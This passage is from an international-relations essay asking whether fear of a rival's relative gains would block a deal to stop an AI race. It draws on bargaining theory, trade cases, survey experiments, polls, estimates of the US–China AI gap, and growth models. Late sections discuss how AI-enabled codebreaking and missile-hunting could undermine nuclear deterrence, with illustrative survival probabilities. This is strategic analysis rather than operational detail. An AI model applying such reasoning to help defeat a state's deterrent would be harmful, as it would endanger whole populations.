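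The calculations so far leave out what a state can do when it falls behind. Morrow (1997) argued in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that a state can meet the threat from a richer rival by spending some of its own gains from trade on arms. If it can protect itself for less than it gained, it is still better off than it would be without trade.

Suppose trade brings the leading state 30 and the trailing state 10. If the leading state spends a fifth of its gain, 6, on its armed forces, the trailing state can match the increase and keep 4. The trailing state loses from the trade only if its rival spends more than 10, a third of its gain, on arms. Most states spend much less than a third of their income on defence, so on this reasoning relative gains should rarely obstruct ordinary trade.

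The argument does not apply well to a deal in which the trailing state stops racing. The state in Morrow's argument is free to match its rival, but the trailing state would have promised not to build the systems it might need to do so. It could buy other weapons, but if those were half as effective for the money, matching the leading state's 6 would cost 12, which is more than the trailing state had gained.

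Arming also has drawbacks beyond its financial cost. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use their arms to deter attack and seize territory, and the arms also affect how they settle other disputes. Both states would save money by limiting their military competition, but they can do so only as far as what Fearon calls the "war constraint" allows. This constraint roughly requires that peace remain at least as attractive to each state as attacking.

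Paying for deterrence, however, makes peace less attractive. Suppose, in another illustration much cruder than the model, that two equally strong states each receive 50 a year in peace. A war would give the winner 100 a year and the loser nothing, remove the winner's need for an army, and cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. With even chances of winning, war is worth an average of 40 a year to each state. If each spends 5 a year on arms, peace is worth 45 and neither attacks. If each spends 15, peace is worth only 35, and both would do better by fighting, even though they are still equally strong.

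One state's military spending can therefore endanger its rival even if the rival keeps pace. The spending lowers what the first state gets from peace, which makes an attack more tempting and forces the rival to arm more heavily to deter one. This lowers what the rival gets from peace too. Fearon derives this damaging feedback loop without assuming that either state is uncertain about whether the other wants to expand. Most accounts of the security dilemma, in which states alarm each other by arming for defence, rely on that uncertainty.

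This gives both AI competitors a reason to want some agreement, since ending an expensive race would leave each with more to lose from war. But that doesn't mean the trailing state should stop alone. Because arms influence how disputes are settled in this model, stopping alone could leave that state with worse terms in every later dispute, such as those over trade or borders, even if the leading state never considered attacking.

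### Could the gains be divided differently?

In his 1998 article, Fearon argues that relative gains can block a mutually beneficial deal only if two conditions hold. The first is that the states cannot credibly promise not to use a relative gain to extract more later. This resembles the cheating problem that neoliberals study, but tit for tat may not solve it, because if the deal has shifted power towards one state, the other may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

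The second condition is that the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their current bargaining power. Fearon objects that scholars who stress relative gains have not explained when or why this would be true. If a deal would favour one partner too much, the partners could presumably change the terms. Grieco replied to this argument in 1993 that real states sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was "implausible" to think they would routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon treats this as an assertion, with some reason, because unequal deals don't show that fear of inequality prevented other deals.

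An AI deal may supply the explanation he found missing. It divides money but not the military lead, so the second condition could hold unless the trailing state bought good enough defences. In the worked example, where war costs 10, the leading state would lose its credible threat if defences cut its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. Those defences would be worth 30 to the trailing state, the whole concession it expects to make.

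### Fear or hard bargaining?

A state may refuse an acceptable deal because it hopes for a better one, not because it fears its rival's gains. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with a bargaining problem, because both sides would prefer many possible agreements to none but disagree about which is best. From outside, this can look exactly like a relative-gains dispute, since both governments are arguing over who gets more.

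His model has two stages. The states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the one they chose. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each state holds out for the deal it prefers and delay harms both until one gives in. Patience helps with enforcement, as Axelrod and Keohane had argued, but it can prolong the bargaining because a better deal that will last for decades is worth waiting for.

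Some invented numbers show the size of this effect. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 a year, and two states must split it 60–40 or 40–60. Without an agreement, each loses 10 a year. Holding out therefore costs a state 50 a year, the 40 it would get by giving in plus the 10 it loses. If its rival gives in first, the state gets an extra 20 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that extra income is worth 100, which equals the cost of holding out for two years. At 5%, it is worth 400, or the cost of eight years. In the version of Fearon's model where a standoff can occur, the average delay would be one year at the 20% rate and four years at the 5% rate.

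Fearon thinks this describes the early Cold War better than a repeated prisoner's dilemma does. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate, yet they continued a costly arms race. Monitoring was part of the problem in the 1950s, since the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, also thought that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. He wrote in 1955 that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

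Satellites later let states check limits on missiles without sending inspectors. Negotiating the 1972 SALT I agreement was still difficult, which Fearon attributes mainly to disputes over anti-missile defences and over which missiles to count and at what levels. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one rivalry and doesn't fully separate bargaining from fear. Dulles, for example, valued a military lead partly for what it would let the United States obtain later, which a rival has reason to fear in Powell's model. Fearon also says that leaders' patience is hard to measure, so he can make only broad comparisons with other cases.

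Why the trailing state rejects an AI offer affects what might change its mind. If it is holding out for a better price, a larger payment may win it over, and the leading state's first offer will probably look mean in retrospect. If it fears what the leading state could later demand, more money may do little unless the money is safe from seizure or buys an adequate defence. The trailing state has an incentive to obscure which reason applies, because talk of national survival could also raise the price.

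The leading state may hold out as well. If it expects its lead to grow, it can reason as Dulles did and wait for its rival to tire, although each year of waiting gives the rival a chance to catch up. Fearon points out that negotiations among many states can discourage such delay, because the others might reach a deal without the holdout. In the talks on the Single European Act, which created the European single market, France and Germany pressured Britain with the prospect of a separate arrangement. That tactic would work much less well on the leading state's closest rival, since a deal to end the race is worth little without the other main competitor.

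## Evidence that publics and governments weigh relative gains

Fear and hard bargaining are just as difficult to tell apart in past negotiations, which limits what case studies can prove. Ideally, a case would show that a state turned down a deal only because its partner would gain more, even though the deal would have made the state richer and it trusted the partner to comply. Governments rarely leave records that show all of this. Surveys offer cleaner tests because researchers can change how a deal divides the gains and keep everything else the same, but surveys measure what citizens think about imaginary deals.

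### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco's main evidence comes from trade. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), he tested realism against neoliberalism on the codes on non-tariff barriers that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks (1973–79). These barriers, such as product standards and licensing procedures, can keep out imports as effectively as a tariff. Grieco followed six codes from 1980 to 1987 and asked why the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, made some of them work and not others.

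According to the study notes on Knowt, the codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, those on technical standards, government purchasing and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) had mixed success, and the rules on subsidies largely failed. Grieco found that the EC cooperated where it was satisfied with its share of the gains and held back where it thought the United States would gain more. For example, it resisted extending the purchasing code to state-owned companies because the United States had fewer of them, so American exporters would have gained access to a large new market and European exporters to a much smaller one.

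Grieco argued that neoliberal theory could not explain this pattern. It predicts more cooperation when governments meet often, but the committees on subsidies and purchasing were among the busiest and the least effective. The purchasing code also had the fewest members, which should have made cooperation easier. The EC limited its cooperation on standards and purchasing even though it was already making large absolute gains from both codes.

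This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Committees may meet often because they have a difficult problem to solve, so the busy but ineffective committees are weak evidence against neoliberalism. On subsidies, the EC thought that American gains would come directly at European expense, and that kind of absolute loss would deter any government. According to the notes, the EC also received more information and contracts under the standards and purchasing codes than it gave, so it seems to have been ahead in relative terms too. Its fear must have been about where deeper cooperation would lead, which is hard to distinguish from holding out for better terms.

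Canada, Australia and Argentina preferred weak anti-dumping rules for all countries, so they blocked an agreement that would have let the United States and the EC keep their existing pricing systems while barring everyone else from creating new ones. A freeze on AI development that let the leading state keep what it had already built would invite the same objection.

### American technology and Japan

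In a 1991 study, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno looked for relative-gains concerns in American policy towards Japan at the end of the 1980s. Japan was a close ally that depended on American protection, but its industries were catching up quickly and the Soviet threat was fading. Mastanduno traced how officials in Washington handled disputes over fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He reported "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the policy process, although the concern did not always decide the outcome.

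The fighter, known as the FSX, is the closest of the three to an AI deal. Japan had wanted to develop its own aircraft, but agreed under American pressure to develop one jointly, based on the F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department then objected that Japanese firms would learn from the project how to compete with the American aerospace industry. In 1989 the administration of George H. W. Bush reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies and restricted Japan's access to flight-control software.

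The United States kept the threat of trade sanctions against Japan in place until the two governments agreed in June 1990 on how Japan would develop and buy satellites. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but Japan largely kept to it. The administration declined to subsidise American firms that were trying to catch up in television technology.

The satellite case is weak evidence of concern about relative gains, because opening the Japanese market also meant more sales for American manufacturers. Another explanation for the whole pattern is that presidents responded to foreign competition according to whether an industry counted as high-tech and whether American firms in it could compete. The FSX case is stronger evidence, since the United States restricted what Japan could learn from a project that the United States had pressed for. But the United States may have wanted the new terms simply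 to get more in return for its technology.

If concern about relative gains did drive the policy, it did so without any prospect of war between the two countries. Powell's account depends on the threat of force, so it doesn't explain this case well. A military explanation doesn't fit Japan's own behaviour well either. In the 1990s Japan appears to have been much more guarded about relative gains with the United States, its main ally, than with China. Governments may therefore worry about losing markets or bargaining power to an ally as well as about losing a war to an enemy.

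### Trade between allies and rivals

Case studies can mislead if researchers pick disputes in which officials complained about rivals. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield used broader evidence in 1993, covering trade between major powers over eighty years from 1905. They assumed that trade has a "security externality", a side effect on military power. Because a stronger ally helps to protect its partner and a stronger rival is a threat, governments should trade more freely with allies.

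Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances had a large effect on trade between two countries, and that the effect was stronger when the world had two dominant powers. They had expected the second result because allies in a two-power world have few other partners, so a state can be more confident that an ally it enriches will still be on its side later.

However, allies also tend to have similar political systems and long-standing business links, which could increase trade without anyone weighing relative gains. The Cold War data are especially hard to interpret, because the Soviet bloc's centrally planned economies would have traded little with the West anyway. Between the world wars, alliances seem to have reduced trade between their members. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) describes the findings on alliances and trade as inconsistent, and argues that only defence pacts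 should be expected to increase trade. This distinction is sensible, because a partner's growing strength is much more welcome if the partner has promised to fight on the same side.

Even if the link is real, it shows only that governments trade less freely with rivals than with allies. A fairly small concern about relative gains could produce that result.

### Do people object when a rival gains more?

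Survey experiments can separate the effect of how a deal divides gains from the effects of everything else in a negotiation. Researchers describe a deal, randomly assign respondents to versions that differ in one detail, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers probably comes from that detail.

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that people's concern about relative gains depended on their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many respondents followed other rules, such as aiming for a fair split. Some compared gains when both sides stood to gain but looked only at their own result when they faced losses. This pattern could matter for the AI offer, because a public that expected to lose the race might care less how well the leading state did.

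Rousseau also surveyed students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Japan was an ally, so they may have been thinking more about economic competition than about war. Because everyone read about the same unequal split, the answers show which partners respondents were wary of, but not how much the inequality itself put them off.

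In 2001 Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro used twelve scenarios that varied how the United States fared relative to its partner, and whether that partner was an ally or an enemy and rich or poor. A sizeable proportion of Americans reasoned like "intuitive neorealists". Their support for trade restrictions was strongest when the United States lost ground to a country that was both wealthy and an enemy, which would fairly describe many AI rivals.

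Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim got a different result in 2017 from a national sample of Americans. They held constant the number of American jobs a trade policy would create and varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. Across the full sample, the partner's gains or losses did not affect support for the policy. But people who thought some groups should dominate others, and people who saw countries as competing for jobs at each other's expense, were more opposed to the policy when it also benefited the partner.

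Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun (2021) asked Americans about agreements in which each country would cut its tariffs by 30%, 60% or 90%. Support was lowest when the United States made the larger cut. Respondents supported agreements tilted in America's favour about as much as balanced ones, though they thought the balanced ones were fairer. This fits Grieco's view that states are defensive. But a preference for fairness would produce much the same answers if people notice unfairness more readily when it hurts them.

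Eddy Yeung and Kai Quek ran the most direct test, a survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018, early in the trade war between the United States and China. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents considered a proposal to lift limits on imports from either China or an unnamed "Country X", and read that this would benefit the citizens of both countries. Half of them also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

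Learning that China would gain more lowered average support by 0.71 points, or about 12% of the scale. If the information had no effect, a drop this large would appear by chance only about four times in 10,000. For Country X the drop was 0.29, which would appear by chance about once in twelve times, so the evidence that Americans mind when any other country gains more than theirs is weak. The evidence that they mind more when that country is China is also only suggestive, because the difference between the two effects, calculated from the published figures, is 0.42, with a margin of error of about 0.5.

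Yeung and Quek classed respondents as nationalists if they agreed that people should support their country even when it is wrong. Nationalists who read that China would gain more rated the policy 2.76 on average, just below the neutral point of 3. Everyone else who read the same text averaged about 4.05. Nationalists were 62 of the 219 people who read it, so the overall average was about 3.7, still favourable.

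In Grieco's terms, these respondents on average had a gap sensitivity above zero, but not high enough to make them oppose this deal. The survey did not specify how much more China would gain, so that sensitivity cannot be calculated from its results.

### When the partner would lose outright

Other respondents in the same survey considered a proposal to impose import limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the other country's citizens. Some of them also read that the foreigners' losses would be significantly greater than the Americans' gains. This information lowered support by 0.80 points when the partner was Country X and by 0.57 when it was China. If people cared only about their country's relative position, it should have raised support, because the policy would leave the United States further ahead.

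Yeung and Quek think that a reluctance to harm others outweighed the appeal of the larger relative gain. Rejecting a deal that benefits both countries leaves foreigners where they were, but supporting a policy that hurts them makes a person partly responsible for the damage. People like to think of themselves as decent, and supporting such a policy makes that harder.

Respondents' written reasons support this explanation. In the China version, the share who mentioned concern for others rose by 16 percentage points when the foreign losses were larger, and the share who gave self-serving reasons fell by the same amount. Most of those who expressed concern said they did not want foreigners to suffer, while others mentioned equality or fairness.

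Fear of retaliation seems unlikely to explain the result, because respondents mentioned it no more often when the foreign losses were larger, and risk-averse people were not especially opposed to the policy. A dislike of waste is harder to rule out, since a policy that harms foreigners more than it benefits Americans makes the world poorer overall. Very few respondents gave this reason, but all who did had read about the larger losses.

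This may also explain why Mutz and Kim found no effect in their full sample. When the partner lost jobs, the United States gained a relative advantage, but the policy also did visible harm, and the two reactions could have cancelled each other out. Yeung and Quek's argument is plausible, although the two surveys were worded differently, and people are especially sensitive to any mention of job losses.

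The finding counts against using Grieco's formula when relative gains favour a country. These respondents supported a policy less as the other country's losses grew, even though their own country would gain from it.

If the same reactions carried over to AI, citizens of the trailing state could reject a transfer without feeling that they had hurt anyone, so little would offset their concern about falling behind. But citizens of the leading state might dislike a policy that plainly impoverished the trailing state, which could make them more willing to pay.

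### American and Chinese reactions to unequal concessions

In April and May 2023, Yeung and Quek ran matching experiments with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens. Respondents imagined a 2025 trade war that was costly to both countries. In the scenario, one country then removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods, and the other removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion, $50 billion or nothing in return. The table gives the percentage of respondents who approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

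| What happened | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Own country gave 100, got 150 back | 77 | 76 |
| Own country gave 100, got 100 back | 79 | 76 |
| Own country gave 100, got 50 back | 63 | 67 |
| Own country gave 100, got nothing back | 60 | 63 |
| Own country received 100, gave 150 back | 67 | 79 |
| Own country received 100, gave 100 back | 72 | 77 |
| Own country received 100, gave 50 back | 69 | 84 |
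| Own country received 100, gave nothing back | 45 | 70 |

Approval was 16 points lower among Americans and 9 points lower among Chinese respondents when they got back half as much as they gave instead of an equal amount. But getting back more than an equal amount did not raise approval further, and approval was hardly higher for getting half back than for getting nothing.

Approval seems to jump once the exchange looks even, rather than rising steadily with each extra dollar as Grieco's formula implies. If people judged AI transfers in the same way, even a very large payment might win little support if it visibly fell short of what their country had given up. That would be a problem for the leading state, because there is no agreed price for dropping out of an AI race.

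When their own country was responding, people showed little desire to come out ahead. Americans approved of returning half about as much as returning the full amount, and fewer than half of them approved of returning nothing. Chinese approval was highest, at 84%, when China returned half, but it was only seven points lower for an equal response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise official policy, which could have raised all their approval ratings. Yeung and Quek tried to limit this by asking about "their country" rather than its leaders. The scenario also reminded respondents in both countries that the trade war was costly to both sides, which may have encouraged them to favour ending it.

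Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, also ran parallel experiments in China and the United States, but studied what happens when one power might overtake the other. They expected the rising power's public to support freer trade between the two countries more than the declining power's public does, because a rising power will have more influence over future trade rules and can use it to benefit its own citizens. Their results supported this.

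China was the rising power in that study. Under a deal that preserved an American lead in AI, China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, and by the same reasoning its public would presumably be less enthusiastic. Chinese support for trade may therefore be a poor guide to how the public would receive such a deal.

Evidence from other countries mostly concerns who the partner is. Allison Carnegie and Nikhar Gaikwad found that both Americans and Indians would rather trade with allies than with adversaries. Tanja Schweinberger and Thomas Sattler surveyed Americans, Australians and Germans, who were generally willing to match an ally's tariff cuts but less willing to match an adversary's. These results are consistent with concern about relative gains, but people may simply trust allies more or like them better.

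### Technology and AI leadership

Few experiments on international cooperation deal with technology. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) is an exception. It reports three survey experiments run in China during the trade war. In those experiments, American protectionism made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. An experiment in Argentina also supported the finding on trade.

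Some of this reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States, but it also made Chinese respondents less supportive of trade in general. These experiments tested responses to unfriendly treatment and did not vary who would gain more from a deal. They still suggest a difficulty for the AI offer, because a leading state that had spent years restricting a rival's access to technology would be making the offer to a public that already resented it.

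A separate experiment by Schweinberger found that accusing the other country of breaking its trade promises lowered support for cooperation in both China and the United States. Such distrust could make an AI deal fail however it divided the gains.

Polls suggest that many Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. In that survey, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. Ratings of worry about China becoming the leader were almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND calls these results a "resounding" endorsement of the idea that the United States must win, which seems a bit strong because a 6 is barely above the middle of the scale.

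The results look more lukewarm in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June. In it, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The two polls used different scales, so the figures don't show that enthusiasm fell between them. In Pew's, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats gave one of the top two answers, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30.

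People can want their country to lead without caring about relative gains. Someone might want American leadership in AI because it would bring better medicine and higher wages to the United States, and not mind if China became equally rich. RAND's survey data offer some support for this distinction. Respondents who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that support for American leadership is largely about seizing the technology's opportunities, while worry about Chinese leadership reflects broader views of China. That interpretation is reasonable, but a correlation in one survey can't confirm it.

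Americans also behave differently as consumers. The AI chat program that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. The people who downloaded it got a useful product and may not have thought about national power at all.

Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, while only 12% thought the United States was ahead. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and the rest were mostly unsure. If the American government offered China a payment to stop racing, voters who think China is ahead might see it as a concession to the winner, or wonder why China would accept it.

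None of these polls measured what people would give up for leadership. A respondent who rates it 10 out of 10 might still accept second place for a large enough payment, or might refuse any sum. The experiments didn't offer anyone a share of AI wealth in return for leaving the race. The trade experiments also included little or nothing about military consequences, which are a trailing state's main reason to refuse such an offer.

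### From public opinion to government policy

Public opinion influences some foreign policy decisions. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public supported it, and they thought that defying the public would be politically damaging. In another experiment, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia showed some British members of parliament unpublished polling about Britain's military presence in the South China Sea. Those who saw it gave opinions closer to the public's than those who did not.

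China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they spend heavily on monitoring public opinion. In 2018 the central government asked for public input on how to respond to American tariff threats, and later defended its retaliation by pointing to public support. It is hard to know how much that support affected the decision, because the government also runs media campaigns to stir up or calm the public during foreign disputes.

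An AI deal would probably give leaders more freedom than a tariff does. Shoppers and exporters notice tariffs, while much of the information about military uses of AI would be secret. A government might know that a rival's systems were improving much faster than the public realised. Voters could then support a generous transfer that alarmed their own generals, or oppose one that the generals thought safe.

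## Whether a lead in AI would become military dominance

Generals would have to judge whether a state could turn an economic or technical lead into usable military force. The relative-gains objection is strongest if the leading state can do this before its rival can respond.

Three things would have to happen for a lead in AI to become military dominance. The leading state's better models would have to give it a lead in research and production, and that lead would have to yield weapons or intelligence that its rival could not match in time. These would then have to be good enough to coerce a government that could answer with nuclear weapons. Suppose the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of dominance is then 9%, which a cautious government might still think too high.

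### How large the American lead is

At the end of 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is its closest rival. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch measures the gap with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmark tests into a single scale.

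Government testers have reached similar figures. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap on cyber tasks, where two leading Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap was somewhat longer on extended cyber operations, which are probably closer to what a military would want.

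In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In one set of coding tests, it beat the best American models then on sale, prompting headlines such as Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline was premature, at least for military purposes. The Decoder reports that CAISI still found Chinese models consistently behind American ones in cyber capability, although CAISI warns that its estimate for Kimi K3 is unusually uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months, and blamed American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

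Other measures make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%, although Stanford's figure in April had been lower. The measures evidently differ, and none of them contradicts a lag of several months. If one model scores 97 out of 100 on a test and another scores 94, the gap is about 3%, but the second model fails twice as often.

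CAISI avoids this problem by comparing odds. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead solves about 91% of them.

A lag measured in months can also mislead, because its importance depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubled every year, a seven-month lead would make the leading state's models about 1.5 times as capable as the trailing state's. If it doubled every three months, the same lead would make them about five times as capable. The difference in capability could therefore grow even if the trailing state stayed seven months behind.

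These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models, and a government deciding whether to sign a deal would care a great deal about those. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a seven-month American lead and suggests that states' incentives at the time of signing may depend sensitively on its size. If so, governments would be deciding whether to sign with poor information about the size of the lead.

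### When an early lead lasts

A seven-month lead is worth little if rivals can always close it. Chinese companies have partly made up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies have also accused six of these companies of distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, but that analysts don't think this explains all of the progress. The leading state might be able to stop distillation, but it can't stop its rivals from developing better methods themselves.

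*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, is the most detailed recent analysis of whether such a lead lasts. It models competition between two economies once AI can do any job a person can. The leader starts ahead in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses AI, and its hardware. The rival copies the technology and catches up in using it, which erodes the lead. But better technology also encourages wider use, and wider use generates experience that improves the technology.

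When hardware is plentiful, a simplified version of the model needs only two equations. Let *x* be the lead in technology and *z* the lead in use. After the initial head start ends, they change at the rates

*x*′ = −*ex* + *bz*

*z*′ = *cx* − *fz*

where *e* and *f* are the rates at which each lead erodes, *b* is how much wider use improves the technology, and *c* is how much better technology widens use. If both leads erode, the rival catches up when *ef* is greater than *bc*. With both erosion rates at 0.2, *ef* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are 0.1, *bc* is only 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are 0.9, *bc* is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing, even though rivals are copying the technology as fast as before.

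The lead also keeps growing if *e* is negative, which means that better AI speeds up AI research more than copying helps the rival. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. A hardware shortage can slow the leader, but it may also protect the lead if the leader uses its higher income to buy chips faster than its rival can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the full model, with head starts lasting from three months to two years. The leader's advantage faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, its income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was set to keep widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% involved self-reinforcing AI progress, and these took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

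A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the rival caught up. This suggests that a trailing state should worry more about whether AI has begun to speed up AI development than about whether the state is five or nine months behind.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values at random from wide ranges, and in five eighths of the range for technology feedback, the feedback is self-reinforcing and the lead always grows. The ranges for *b* and *c* were not based on any data. Different ranges would have produced very different shares, so the conditions for catching up are more informative than the number of runs that met them. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that countries can deploy AI reliably.

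Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer before trying to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. Medium-strength measures prevented a 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of the runs with it. A trailing state that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a strong reason to resist early, when it knows least about whether one is coming.

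Sytsma notes that economic dominance does not by itself allow the leader to coerce anyone, and leaves open whether it would lead to military power. But a large enough economic lead would help. If the leader's income were 100 times its rival's, it could match the rival's entire economy by spending 1% of its own on arms. Morrow's argument that a state can usually afford to match a richer rival's military spending would no longer apply, though it would still hold if the gap were only 30%.

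### From better models to new weapons

Better AI models do not immediately make a country's military stronger. According to Caixin's summary of the Stanford report, AI rivals people in science and coding, but robots succeed at only 12% of real-world tasks. The summary also puts China ahead in robots, so the country with the best models may not be the one that can manufacture fastest. An AI system could design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, build thousands of copies and train soldiers to use them.

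A seven-month lead is short compared with the time most large construction projects take. According to Finke, the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, though the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four. Warships and satellite networks generally take years. By the time the leading state had a new weapon in service, its rival might have equally good models and a weapon design of its own. To gain military dominance, the leading state would need either a much longer lead or AI that sped up factories as well as research.

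Software is different because a state can use it almost as soon as it exists. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives only the defenders OpenAI trusts time to fix their systems. A short lead is therefore most likely to matter in hacking and codebreaking, although a rival can quickly remove the advantage by repairing the flaw it relies on.

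### The December 2026 cryptography findings

One government can learn of a security-relevant AI discovery before others do. For example, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Before the announcement, the companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

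The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Nothing in the statement suggests that the United States has used the weaknesses against anyone. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes American agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a narrower threat to particular targets, but it is not evidence of one.

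Even a brief lead in codebreaking could have lasting value. The National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The United States could presumably do the same to its rivals. New encryption protects messages sent after the switch but not those already copied. A state that could read old messages for only a few months might learn years of secrets.

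The case also suggests how such an advantage can disappear. If two companies could find the weaknesses separately, a third might do so soon, and the companies themselves point out that there are laboratories outside the United States. The American government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which also alerted China. A government that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had reason to keep quiet. But the United States has a great deal of its own data to protect, and it may have given the warning because it expected to lose more from secrecy than it would gain.

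A trailing state may not find this very reassuring. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. When the findings did concern systems in use, the company kept the methods secret. This was responsible, since publishing them could have helped criminals. But it means foreign governments will tend to hear least about the discoveries that matter most to them, and will have to guess what the leading state knows.

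### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state that can read a rival's messages is still far from able to dictate terms to it. A nuclear-armed rival doesn't need to match the leading state's weapons as long as it can retaliate after an attack. To threaten that rival's survival safely, the leading state would have to destroy, intercept or disable almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could gain overwhelming power over every other state, though they expected rivals to sabotage such a project first.

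Missiles on submarines and trucks survive mainly because they are hard to find. AI could search satellite images, radar signals and underwater sound much faster than human analysts. A truck that moves every few hours is safe only if finding it takes longer than that. AI might also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, or help hackers block a launch order.

These methods are more dangerous when combined. Suppose a state has 200 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that at least one missile gets through, first without missile defence and then with a defence that stops 90% of the surviving missiles.

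| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of surviving missiles | At least one gets through, no defence | At least one gets through, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Almost certain | 63% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |

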